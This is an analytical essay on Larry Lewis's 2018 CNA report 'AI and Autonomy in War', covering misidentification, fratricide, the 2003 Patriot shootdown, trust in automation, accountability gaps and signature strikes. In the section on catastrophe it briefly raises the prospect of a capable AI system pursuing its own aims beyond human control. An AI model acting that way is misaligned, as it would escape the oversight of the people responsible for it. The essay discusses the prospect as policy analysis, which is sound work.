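# Larry Lewis's "AI and Autonomy in War" (CNA, 2018) and the risks of military AI

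## What the report is and the debate it entered

Larry Lewis's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) is a 40-page paper on the risks of using artificial intelligence (AI) in armed conflict. Lewis was then director of the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at CNA, a non-profit research organisation in Virginia that analyses military operations for the US government. He compared the dangers people talked about most, such as machines that turn on humanity or weapons whose errors nobody is held responsible for, with those he expected to cause civilian casualties and fratricide (mistaken attacks on friendly forces). He concluded that the most discussed dangers carried little operational risk and that harm would come mostly from neglected matters: how armed forces test systems, train the people who use them, collect data and give orders. He addressed his recommendations to states and to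 international forums.

CNA cleared Lewis (2018) for public release on 24 August 2018, and its page for the paper gives 28 August as the publication date. The paper belongs to CNA's Occasional Paper series, in which authors give their own opinions, and CNA attached a notice that these are not necessarily its views or those of the Department of the Navy. Lewis did the work under federal contract N00014-16-D-5003. So the paper does not state US policy, though Lewis is close to the people who make it.

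In "AI and Autonomy in War", Lewis reasons mainly from past operations, above all the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and four of the works in his bibliography are his own. The report contains no scenarios, new data or forecasts, apart from his view that general AI, a machine with a person's range of mental abilities, was a distant and perhaps unreachable goal. When he calls a risk low, he is judging from where deaths have come from before, not estimating a probability. A reader who expects future wars to differ from Iraq and Afghanistan has reason to discount his ranking of the risks.

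### Lewis's earlier work

Lewis trained as a chemist and spent a decade studying what had gone wrong in real operations. CNA's biographical page *Larry Lewis* lists him as the lead author of many "lessons learned" studies for the US Department of Defense. With Sarah Sewall he wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study for the generals running the war in Afghanistan. One of them, David Petraeus, called it "the first comprehensive assessment of the problem of civilian protection". Lewis then advised the State Department, and CNA's *Larry Lewis, Ph.D* credits him with writing the 2016 executive order on civilian casualties. He now leads CNA's programme on reducing harm to civilians, according to Lawfare's *Larry Lewis*.

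Five months before the August report, CNA (2018) published a companion paper by Lewis, *Redefining Human Control*, which contains most of the evidence for the report's argument. Its central finding is that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, which means mistaking a civilian or a friendly unit for a valid military target. Because people had made those decisions to fire, Lewis inferred that putting a person at the trigger would not by itself protect civilians from autonomous weapons.

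In April 2018 he took this argument to Geneva, to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty through which states ban or restrict particular weapons. He had previously served on the US delegation there. At a side event on 10 April he described to diplomats cases in which human judgment had failed. One was a 2010 helicopter strike in the Afghan province of Uruzgan that caused 23 civilian casualties, which CNA's press release (2018) misdated to 2003. According to Digital Watch's summary of the talk, *The human-machine relationship* (2018), Lewis thought that broader human involvement might work better than having a person decide the final engagement. He also told the audience that AI could produce better humanitarian outcomes. In late August he returned with a statement for CNA, complaining that states and other groups were "still talking past one another".

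### The debate in 2018

Much of the public debate over military AI in 2018 was about Google. Since September 2017 the company had supplied software to Project Maven, a Department of Defense programme that used AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) recounts that in April about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to pull out, and a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google then promised not to develop AI for weapons.

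Google removed the promise from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The company has since agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against that deal, but this time management did not give in.

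AI researchers also protested on 18 July 2018, at a conference in Stockholm, with a pledge to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised it. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals among the signatories, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Lewis wrote of "hundreds" of organisations, which overstates Conn's count. The organisers excluded drones under human control and systems that only shoot at other weapons. The second exclusion somewhat narrows the disagreement with Lewis, since air defence was his main example of a setting where machines could already tell targets apart.

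States had been discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW for four years by Lewis's count. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), said the talks were in their fifth consecutive year. Human Rights Watch (2018) announced in April that the number of countries calling for a ban had risen from 22 to 26, with China among the newcomers, and proposed that states conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2019. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States refused to negotiate new law. The expert group adopts its reports by consensus, so the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the options without choosing among them: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further work on applying existing law, or no new legal measures.

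Human Rights Watch (2018) observed that virtually every state at the April meeting said people must keep control over the use of force. In August, ICRAC (2018), a committee of scientists and scholars who favour arms control for robots, welcomed a "general consensus" on the point. Lewis argued that this consensus had led delegates to treat having a person pull the trigger as the solution to every problem, and so to pay too little attention to the planning, intelligence work and training that come before it.

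That is a fair description of some campaigners, who wanted a person to control target selection in each attack. It is less fair to the debate as a whole, in which others had already made part of Lewis's argument. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, had included weapon design, testing and operator training in their definition of control. The expert group considered human involvement at every stage, from political direction before development to assessment after use.

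Lewis's point about Maven was stronger. Diplomats were concentrating on weapons that fire by themselves, but when he wrote, no American system had met the conditions that trigger the senior review required for some autonomous weapons under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. AI that helps people find targets was already in use. Public attention has shifted less than one might expect. Just Security, a US forum on national security law, still describes much of the debate as centred on autonomous weapons, which are one of several kinds of military AI that can affect civilians.

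### Terms the argument depends on

Lewis's case rests first on the difference between narrow AI, which does a specific task, and general AI, which could handle a wide range of cognitive tasks as a person can. His example of narrow AI was AlphaGo, the Google program that beat human champions at the board game Go but would have had to start from scratch if the board size changed. Lewis expected only narrow AI in the wars of the near future, and several of his conclusions fail without that premise.

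Autonomy is a system's ability to decide and act with little or no human intervention. It overlaps with AI but is distinct from it. Maven's software used AI but did not fire weapons, while an air-defence battery can launch a missile automatically by following fixed rules, without AI. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In its *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots uses nearly the same wording to describe the weapons it wants to ban.

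International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish civilians from military targets, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. It does not make every civilian death a crime. Lewis stressed that IHL balances military necessity and humanity, and he wanted states to judge autonomous weapons by that balance rather than by a standard of zero error. He measured risk by inadvertent engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the force did not mean to hit. Directive 3000.09 uses a close equivalent, "unintended engagement", and the U.S. government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW, cites reducing such events as one of the directive's purposes.

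The targeting process runs from a commander's intent through planning, intelligence and approval to the decision to fire. NATO divides deliberate targeting into six phases. The Dutch researcher Merel Ekelhof, who spoke alongside Lewis in Geneva, argued in the Naval War College Review (2018) that any analysis of human control should start from the targeting process. Lewis built on Ekelhof's work.

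At the end of that sequence a human can have either of two roles, which people often blur when they discuss control. A weapon with a human "in the loop" proposes a target and waits for a person to approve the attack, while one with a human "on the loop" attacks unless a person stops it. If the operator is slow, distracted or cut off by jamming, only the second weapon fires. The International Committee of the Red Cross thought that human control over the last step would probably remain necessary, but CNA's March paper records that the power to cancel an attack might be enough. The Stockholm organisers, however, defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one for which no person makes the final decision to authorise force, which seems to include a weapon that a human can only stop.

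### Lids on coffee cups

Lewis illustrated his thesis with a story about BP. When Tony Hayward became chief executive in 2007, he vowed to make safety his top priority. His new rules required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking and banned texting while driving. Three years later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Lewis asked whether the international community was likewise focusing on minor risks while "a disaster is brewing unseen".

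He took the story almost word for word, with a footnote, from a 2012 article by Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes, which Harvard Business Review Press later reprinted as *Managing risks* (2020). Kaplan and Mikes were attacking managers who treat risk as a matter of making rules and getting staff to follow them. Lewis drew a different lesson, that an organisation has to identify its chief risks first or it will guard against the wrong ones.

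The history of the Deepwater Horizon disaster supports Lewis up to a point. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, found that BP had attended to the safety of individual workers but neglected "process safety", such as hazard analysis, design and maintenance. BP could point to a fall of roughly 75 percent in injuries and spills since 1999, the numbers its managers watched, but the larger hazard remained. The commission also concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks adequately without effective government oversight, which helps the case for binding rules on weapons more than Lewis's account suggests.

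The comparison also assumes what Lewis has to show. It was clear which of BP's risks mattered once the rig blew up, but nobody knew this about military AI in August 2018, so the story illustrates his thesis without adding evidence for it. Someone who fears general AI could use the same story to support their own view, because BP failed to prepare for a rare catastrophe that its ordinary accident figures did not reveal. Lewis ranks the risks of AI largely by the kinds of accident that armed forces have already had.

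### Three positions

Lewis regarded compliance with international humanitarian law as necessary but insufficient, and wanted armed forces to add safeguards at every stage from development to the decision to fire. He opposed a ban, partly because he thought AI could prevent some of the kinds of misidentification he had spent years cataloguing.

Those who want new law focus on the weapon itself. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 76 non-governmental organisations in 2018, sought a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons before any state fielded them. Human Rights Watch argued that machines lack compassion, that proportionality requires human judgment, and that it would often be unfair to hold a person responsible for what a robot unforeseeably did. On this view, good training and testing are welcome but do not remove the central wrong of delegating a decision to kill.

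Officials who put speed of adoption first have shown this mainly through spending and contract terms. In 2018 the Department of Defense was already seeking a military edge from AI under a programme called the Third Offset. Just Security reported that the department's budget for fiscal year 2026 included over $13 billion for AI, but could find nobody there assigned to steer that investment towards civilian protection. The department has also insisted that AI companies accept any lawful military use of their models. Nolan reported that when Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

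Like these officials, Lewis wanted armed forces to use AI and saw no need for a ban, but by December 2019 he was criticising them in public. He wrote in the online journal War on the Rocks that the Department of Defense had "done little to act on promises to address safety risks" unique to AI, or to use the technology to make conflict safer.

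## How Lewis thinks military AI leads to unintended harm

Lewis expects AI to cause harm in much the same way as soldiers with ordinary weapons already do. A person or a system misidentifies a target, and the people who could correct the mistake are out of reach, badly informed or too trusting. If he is right, an armed force can prevent much of the harm long before anyone fires.

### What happened in Afghanistan and Iraq

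CNA (2018) found that civilians in Afghanistan were killed as often because they were misidentified as because they were near a real target, which many people assume is the main cause. In May 2011, soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one of them with what looked like a slung weapon. Insurgents had attacked the post every day of the previous week. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others, aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves, so the soldiers took them for men.

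Such cases do not show that a machine would do better, since software trained to find armed men might also have mistaken the sickles for weapons. They also do not give an error rate, because CNA counts the mistakes but not the occasions when soldiers watched a suspicious group and rightly held their fire. A fair comparison between people and machines needs both counts.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 percent. The sample is small, and one event dominates it. At Nasiriyah, A-10 pilots attacked a company of marines at least eight times after hearing that no friendly forces were north of a bridge, and US fire killed at least ten of the marines. The 17 percent share may not be unusual, because New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* cites estimates of up to 20 percent for wars in general. These casualties show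 that trained people with radios lose track of their own side, but they reveal little about automated weapons, which figure in only one of the three cases CNA describes.

Lewis's comparison of drones with manned aircraft is more useful to his argument. In Afghanistan, drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of manned aircraft, even though they carried high-resolution cameras and precise weapons and admirers had called their attacks surgical. Lewis blamed a complicated command structure and poor exchange of information. The Uruzgan strike of 2010 illustrates the problem, although helicopters fired the missiles. Analysts watching a drone's video told its crew that children were present, but the warning never reached the ground troops who had to decide whether to attack.

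CNA limits the drone result to that period and setting, and does not report whether drones flew harder missions. People piloted these aircraft remotely, so the figure does not measure how often an autonomous weapon would err. The explanation still applies to AI. Forces trusted the drone's cameras and weapons to protect civilians and adopted inadequate targeting procedures, and they could easily do the same with a target-recognition program that scores well in tests.

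Lewis argues that better procedures saved lives in Afghanistan, as they should if the causes of civilian harm are procedural. New approval rules in 2005, a tactical directive in 2007 and a revision in 2008 had failed to stop the worst incidents. In May 2009, an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by the US estimate. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force, made protecting civilians a priority. Planners looked for alternatives to artillery and bombs, such as placing snipers in advance. Intelligence units spent more time learning what normal life in an area looked like, so that troops would be less likely to mistake it for a threat.

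These changes left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, apparently without compromising its missions or its own safety. Lewis gives no figures for the decline in either of his 2018 papers, and he had helped write the studies behind the changes. Still, this is the closest thing to a practical test of his theory so far.

### Control before the trigger

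Lewis used these lessons to build what he called a framework for comprehensive human control. One part is military operations, including the rules of engagement and the targeting process. Another is institutional development, in which a force buys and tests equipment, writes doctrine and trains people before operations begin. Law and policy apply to both. Lewis put assessment at the centre because a force that does not study its mistakes will not know which of the other parts to change. In Afghanistan, analysts examined several hundred incidents and recommended different changes for airstrikes, checkpoints, artillery and vehicle movements.

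A force can make up for a weakness in one part of an operation by acting in another. If a program confuses farm tools with rifles, for instance, planners can keep it away from farmland, or a commander can require confirmation from a second source before an attack.

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, supports this wider view with field research and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. Intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, so software that assists them can influence who dies without controlling a weapon. Ekelhof also warns that careless use of such software could cause an unacceptable loss of control. Lewis's framework covers where people can exercise control but not how much is enough, so a force could cite its many stages of planning to excuse having nobody competent at the last one.

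### The Patriot shootdown of 2 April 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can fire automatically. On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a Navy F/A-18 returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. An E-3C radar aircraft had reported the jet as friendly, but Patriot's own track listed it as unknown, and nobody matched that report to the track. According to CNA, the system then classified the jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area Patriot was defending.

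CNA identifies five points before the final decision at which people could have prevented this:

- Planners placed Patriot batteries in the Karbala Gap, in central Iraq.
- They set up no return corridors, the agreed routes that help to keep homebound aircraft safe from their own side.
- The E-3 crew did not work towards a common picture of the airspace over the available data links.
- Patriot operators did not keep track of nearby aircraft or compare their radar data with other information, because their training and doctrine had not emphasised it.
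- Nobody discussed the engagement with higher headquarters, which might have known more.

The list strongly supports Lewis's framework, since any of these steps might have saved White and none required a more sophisticated weapon. Some would have had drawbacks, though. After the shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, thought this effectively took the system out of the war, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for units to ask permission first.

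Lewis describes the last step differently in his two 2018 papers. In the August report, the system recommended a target and the operator approved it. In the March paper, the operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode and the system fired by itself a few seconds later, although later in that paper he describes the shot as "pending operator approval".

Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) supports the version in which the system fired by itself. Patriot had already shot down a British Tornado in March, and commanders had responded by keeping launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. On 2 April the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to an instruction to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Hawley also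 thinks that electromagnetic interference, not the F/A-18, produced a false ballistic missile track, and that the interceptor found the jet while searching for its target.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a third account, from the military's own summary, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account deserves more weight, because he studied the shootdowns for the Army and can explain how an order to get ready might appear in a summary as an order to launch.

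The case supports Lewis's argument if an operator approved the shot, because a person was then in the loop and failed. If Hawley is right, nobody knowingly decided to fire, and a separate approval step of the kind many campaigners want might have exposed the misunderstanding. The remedy would then be better controls, so that a director can't fire without meaning to, rather than training operators to question the machine before approving. Yet Lewis (2019) used the approval version again in *AI Safety*, a paper for the US Navy, as an example of excessive trust.

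### Five risk factors and their remedies

Patriot's software followed fixed rules. Lewis thought AI and greater autonomy would add to the dangers, and his August report pairs each risk with a remedy.

Lewis began with lost communications. Units in war often misunderstand each other, but they usually sort it out by continuing to talk. Nobody can do this with an autonomous vehicle that is keeping radio silence or whose signals the enemy is jamming. In 2018 Lewis said only that developers should build in protections. By 2019 he was proposing more specifically that if the risk of jamming is unacceptable, the commander can have the vehicle return to a set location or switch to a secondary mission.

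Removing the human operator also makes errors harder to catch. A person who sees two instruments disagree can stop and investigate, but an autonomous system may have nobody to alert. The problem is worse when the data agree but are wrong. Lewis wanted systems to use one another's data to catch such errors, but this helps only when the sources do not share the same fault. In the Patriot case, The Washington Post reported, staff at two batteries and the command centre all believed they were seeing the same missile, and their agreement made the operators more confident.

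Testing is harder for AI because conventional methods suit systems that follow rules and behave predictably. A system that learns may also change after testing, so that troops end up using a version that was never tested. Lewis called for new testing methods but did not describe any. Hawley's history of Patriot suggests that predictable software also needs closer testing. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The same logic was much more likely to misidentify objects at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks.

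Flaws in data can also be harder to notice. Armed forces often do not record the information their operations produce, or they keep it in formats that are hard to use, such as PowerPoint slides. A model trained on the usable remainder may work well in one region and badly in another. Lewis wanted forces to check their data for bias and to collect training data as part of intelligence work. His 2019 paper added that an enemy could tamper with the data so that a decision aid overlooks a threat or proposes an airliner as a target.

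Lewis discussed trust at greatest length. Some units in Iraq and Afghanistan trusted new equipment too little and kept familiar but inferior weapons. Others trusted their radar more than its performance justified, or used a new system for something it was not meant to do. Lewis recommended combining hands-on training with honest measurement of a system's performance to build "appropriate trust", which means relying on a system only as far as its abilities in a given setting warrant. The Army had already begun to familiarise units with new systems before deployment, and Lewis found that those units made better-informed choices about what to use.

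Hawley's experience is less encouraging. According to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the Army general who requested a review of the Patriot shootdowns worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". By 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question the system, but it had not substantially lengthened their training and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still appeared in tests. Hawley doubted that training could ever fully solve the problem, because people are very bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and then stepping in at the right moment.

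For that reason, some critics would start with design. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues more generally that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and that little can be done about oversight once a system is in service.

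Lewis would accept much of this, since his framework includes development and testing, but he and Ding disagree about how well the existing process works. Lewis thought that slow American procurement, which took an average of 91 months from requirement to first availability, helped ensure quality. Ding argues that the usual process involves a system's users too late to change the design. The Patriot record supports Ding's view and suggests that Lewis expected too much of training.

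### Civilian harm, fratricide, accidents and escalation

Lewis has much better evidence on civilian deaths and friendly fire than on accidents or escalation. His 2019 paper lists several ways besides misidentification that forces harm civilians. People may enter the target area at the last minute or be hidden inside a building. Troops may shoot when they could have waited, or fail to recognise a medical facility. Better image recognition would help with some of these problems, but it cannot detect people hidden inside a building.

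In most of the fratricide cases Lewis analysed, someone on the same side knew the target was friendly, but that information never reached the shooter. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact would similarly be unable to receive it. Friendly fire in the air remains a danger. New Lines reported a non-fatal case in Kuwait in 2026, but the incident is evidence against AI only if investigators trace the error to software.

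Lewis's main concern about accidents was collisions with military or civilian craft. His example is the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, which hit a commercial vessel after its crew did not use available digital information about nearby shipping. Ding describes a collision two months later, in August 2017, in which the USS John McCain struck an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the navigation software. Both ships had crews, so these cases show how people and software fail together but can't be used to estimate how often an unmanned ship would collide.

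Lewis mentioned escalation in only one sentence of the 2018 report. While discussing lost communications, he observed that failures of command and control could increase the risk of "inadvertent actions leading to escalation between States". The Navy paper explains how this might happen. An unmanned aircraft could cross a contested border because its software did something its operators had not predicted. A vessel could collide with a foreign ship, or move in a way that the other side mistook for preparation to attack. The rival state might then feel justified in using force.

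This is plausible, but Lewis gives no case in which an autonomous system started such a chain of events and no estimate of how likely one is. Ding considers an accident at sea one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China, which would make even a rare collision important. In Ding's best historical example, from 1979, someone inserted a training tape into a missile-warning computer just as a circuit briefly failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that did not exist. The false warning came from the United States' own computer, so the case is closer to the Patriot problem than to a stray drone provoking a rival.

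The Navy paper also proposes nine ways to make autonomous weapons safer:

1. Shape the surroundings, for example by siting a checkpoint so that soldiers have longer to react.
2. Plan the operation so that warnings or other steps come before lethal force.
3. Build in safer options, such as the ability to disable a ship.
4. Keep track of who is where before any decision to fire arises.
5. Choose a level of autonomy that suits the threat and the setting.
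6. Have informed people supervise the system and intervene when conditions change.
7. Limit the weapon's effects, or the places and targets it may attack.
8. Let unmanned systems take risks that would lead a soldier to fire in self-defence.
9. Program a safe response to lost communications.

Lewis meant these measures to prevent mistaken attacks, and most of them would probably help to prevent a crisis as well. The eighth could have the opposite effect. An unmanned vessel has no crew at risk, so it may hold its fire and move in for a closer look. This protects a fishing boat that it might otherwise have attacked, but if the other vessel is a foreign warship, its captain may mistake the approach for an attack. To avoid that kind of escalation, a navy has to consider how a rival will interpret its machines' behaviour, and none of the nine measures deals with this directly.

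## The four fears Lewis rated as low risks, and his opponents' case

Before discussing the failures he expected, Lewis reviewed four common fears: that AI would destroy humanity, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody would be held accountable for their errors, and that the weapons could not tell civilians from combatants. He thought all four deserved debate, but he expected the problems people feared to add few deaths in war. In his view, the people who held these fears assumed a technology that did not exist or overlooked the procedures surrounding a weapon.

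### Catastrophe

Elon Musk made the best argument for early action. Lewis quotes him as saying that by the time governments react to AI "it's too late". Stephen Hawking had also warned that AI could end the human race. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the disaster is near, because nobody could undo it.

Lewis answered that both men were talking about general AI, which would remain science fiction for the near future. He cited a 2016 Stanford panel that found no imminent threat, and one researcher's estimate that general AI might be 50 to 250 years away. Existing programs, like AlphaGo, had to start learning again when the rules changed.

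That premise no longer holds. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, carry out long projects as an agent and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The model used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

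Armed forces use such models too. The US military identifies targets with Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, reported that this system uses Anthropic's Claude and was assisting targeting in Iran. Lewis's expectation that wars in the near future would involve only narrow AI proved wrong within eight years.

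This doesn't prove Musk right, because his scenario also requires a system that pursues its own aims and has the power to achieve them, and nothing in Maven's record comes close to that. But Lewis rates the risk as low only because the technology is far off. He gives no reason to expect that people would keep control of a more capable system.

### Unlawfulness and the public conscience

The Martens Clause dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. It holds that in cases that treaties don't cover, people are still protected by principles from established usage, "the laws of humanity" and the requirements of public conscience. According to Lewis, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia regard the clause as redundant or as an aid to interpreting other law. Public disgust could make a weapon unlawful only if the clause is itself a source of law, which is the broadest reading. Lewis accepted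 that reading for the sake of argument.

In a 2013 text that Lewis quotes, Human Rights Watch relied on a survey of 1,000 Americans. Of those with a view, 68 percent opposed fully autonomous weapons and 32 percent favoured their development. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 percent opposed them. Human Rights Watch concluded that such reactions raised "serious concerns under the Martens Clause".

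Lewis replied that answers depend on how pollsters word the question, and that opinion about new technology changes quickly. People once feared the telephone and the computer. He preferred the approach of the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had compared polls, expert opinion and public debate as guides to conscience. Sparrow favoured a debate in which people with many perspectives give reasons for their positions, so that evidence can change minds.

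Lewis is right that a poll is a poor basis for law, but Human Rights Watch had claimed less than he suggests. In the passage he quotes, it asked states to take public views "into account", which is compatible with the debate he wanted. His comparison with the telephone is also weak, because people came to accept telephones by using them, whereas some of the strongest objectors to autonomous weapons were soldiers, who already knew a good deal about weapons. Sparrow's method gives states a way to settle the question, but it doesn't favour Lewis's side, since a well-run debate might still end in support for a ban.

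Human Rights Watch has since objected on other legal grounds. Its *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a 61-page report, written with a Harvard law clinic, which concludes that these weapons would violate the rights to life, privacy, peaceful assembly and remedy, in peacetime as well as in war. Lewis had put policing outside his subject. He used the same boundary to dismiss *Slaughterbots*, a campaign film about swarms of small armed drones. He argued that the law of war does not apply if a regime kills its own citizens, and that an army that attacks civilians is already breaking that law, so a new treaty would add nothing. The same argument would count against the ban on producing and stockpiling chemical weapons, which states had good reason to adopt even though gassing civilians had long been a crime.

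### Accountability

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued that it is fair to blame a machine's maker or operator only if that person had control over it, meaning they could predict and influence what it would do. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so he argued that past some point neither person has that control. Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons, and Lewis reports that both considered the gap a reason not to use such systems in war.

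Lewis thought an accountability gap would arise only if general AI made decisions with broad autonomy. He saw a narrow AI system as a tool, like a cruise missile. After a tragedy, investigators examine everyone from the operator to the top of the chain of command. Whoever decided to use the weapon is responsible for a malfunction "if the fault could have been anticipated".

With that condition, Lewis lets Matthias's argument back in. He worried that AI systems can defy "complete predictability" in testing and may change afterwards. If one fails in a way that nobody could have anticipated, then under his own rule nobody is to blame. This can happen with a narrow system that learns, not only with general AI.

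Lewis's best reply is that a commander who uses a system known to be unpredictable has taken a foreseeable risk, even if the particular error was a surprise. States also owe reparation for unlawful acts by their forces, whichever individual was at fault. These points narrow the gap considerably, but only if investigators can find out what the system did. The US military could not answer that question in the one case where it has had to do so about a named victim.

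On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Department of Defense acknowledged one civilian casualty and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

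It remains unknown whether Maven had anything to do with al-Rawi's death. Not knowing matters more to Lewis's argument than the answer itself, because a chain of command can't be held accountable for using a tool if it keeps no record of using it.

The chain of command did not reliably answer for mistakes before AI either. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) begins with US strikes that officials explained as errors, including the 2015 bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients. Azmat Khan's earlier investigation for The New York Times, listed on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, found flawed intelligence, faulty targeting and "scant accountability". People evidently escape blame without AI, which weakens the claim that AI creates the problem. But it also makes Lewis's promise that "the process will be the same as for a human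 soldier" less reassuring than he intended.

### Telling civilians from combatants

In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch repeats its long-standing warning that autonomous weapons would struggle to make this distinction and so put civilians in grave danger. The distinction can be hard to make when a combatant wears no uniform or is trying to surrender.

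Lewis replied that it depends on the setting. A machine can easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner by how they move, but may fail to tell an insurgent from a villager who keeps a gun for self-defence. Armed forces should therefore certify each system for the settings in which it works and use it nowhere else. The rule is sound, but a force may not keep to it in wartime, when commanders want to use a system wherever the enemy is.

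Sparrow, as Lewis reports the argument, would require the machine to be perfectly accurate, because one can expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis objected that soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen had made decisions that killed civilians. But he was describing mistakes, and one can expect soldiers never to aim at civilians while knowing that they will sometimes hit them by accident. A better objection is that no existing weapon would meet a standard of perfection.

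Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offered a standard that armed forces could apply, under which an autonomous weapon must pose no more risk to civilians than a soldier would. They reasoned that society accepts some risk from medicines and bridges because these do enough good, but an autonomous weapon's benefits, such as lower costs and safer troops, go mainly to the force that uses it. It would be wrong, they argued, to gain those benefits by moving risk onto local people. Lewis adopted this standard and proposed checking whether new systems meet it by comparing their records with those of existing ones.

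The standard has two difficulties. Simpson and Müller held that when a bridge fails under conditions beyond its design limits, nobody is responsible. Anyone who applies their reasoning to weapons accepts a small responsibility gap, which Lewis denied existed. The standard's result also depends on whether one measures risk per strike or over a whole campaign.

An AI system can reduce civilian harm per strike yet increase total harm if it leads to more strikes. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and harms 4 civilians per 100 strikes, or 40 in all. It then adopts an AI system that halves the rate to 2 per 100 but finds targets so quickly that the force carries out 3,000 strikes, harming 60 civilians. With the rate halved, total harm falls only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

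A commander might reply that the extra strikes shorten the war or stop fighters who would have killed civilians. That could be true, but the commander would need evidence other than a lower error rate. Since Simpson and Müller wanted to protect the population from taking on the army's risks, the total seems the better measure.

Israel's campaign in Gaza has raised the same issue in practice. The Israeli army says its AI systems make attacks more precise. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that the systems also accelerated civilian deaths by producing thousands of targets quickly, though it doesn't treat AI as the only cause.

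### Signature strikes

Lewis did take one danger in the discrimination debate very seriously. In Pakistan, the US had carried out signature strikes with drones, attacking people whose identities were unknown but whose behaviour matched that of militants. These strikes killed noncombatants, including several hostages. The standard for choosing a target was unclear, so it was hard to notice that it was wrong.

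Machine learning could repeat this on a larger scale. A program searches far more data than an analyst could and finds patterns associated with membership in an armed group. It then flags other people who fit those patterns, often without giving a reason that a person could check. A man who drives between certain villages and changes phones often might be a courier or a trader. If analysts can't see which details led to the match, they don't know what evidence would refute it. Lewis called this opacity of targeting. He thought that using such results without independent verification might violate the law, and he wanted national policies to rule out using AI for signature strikes.

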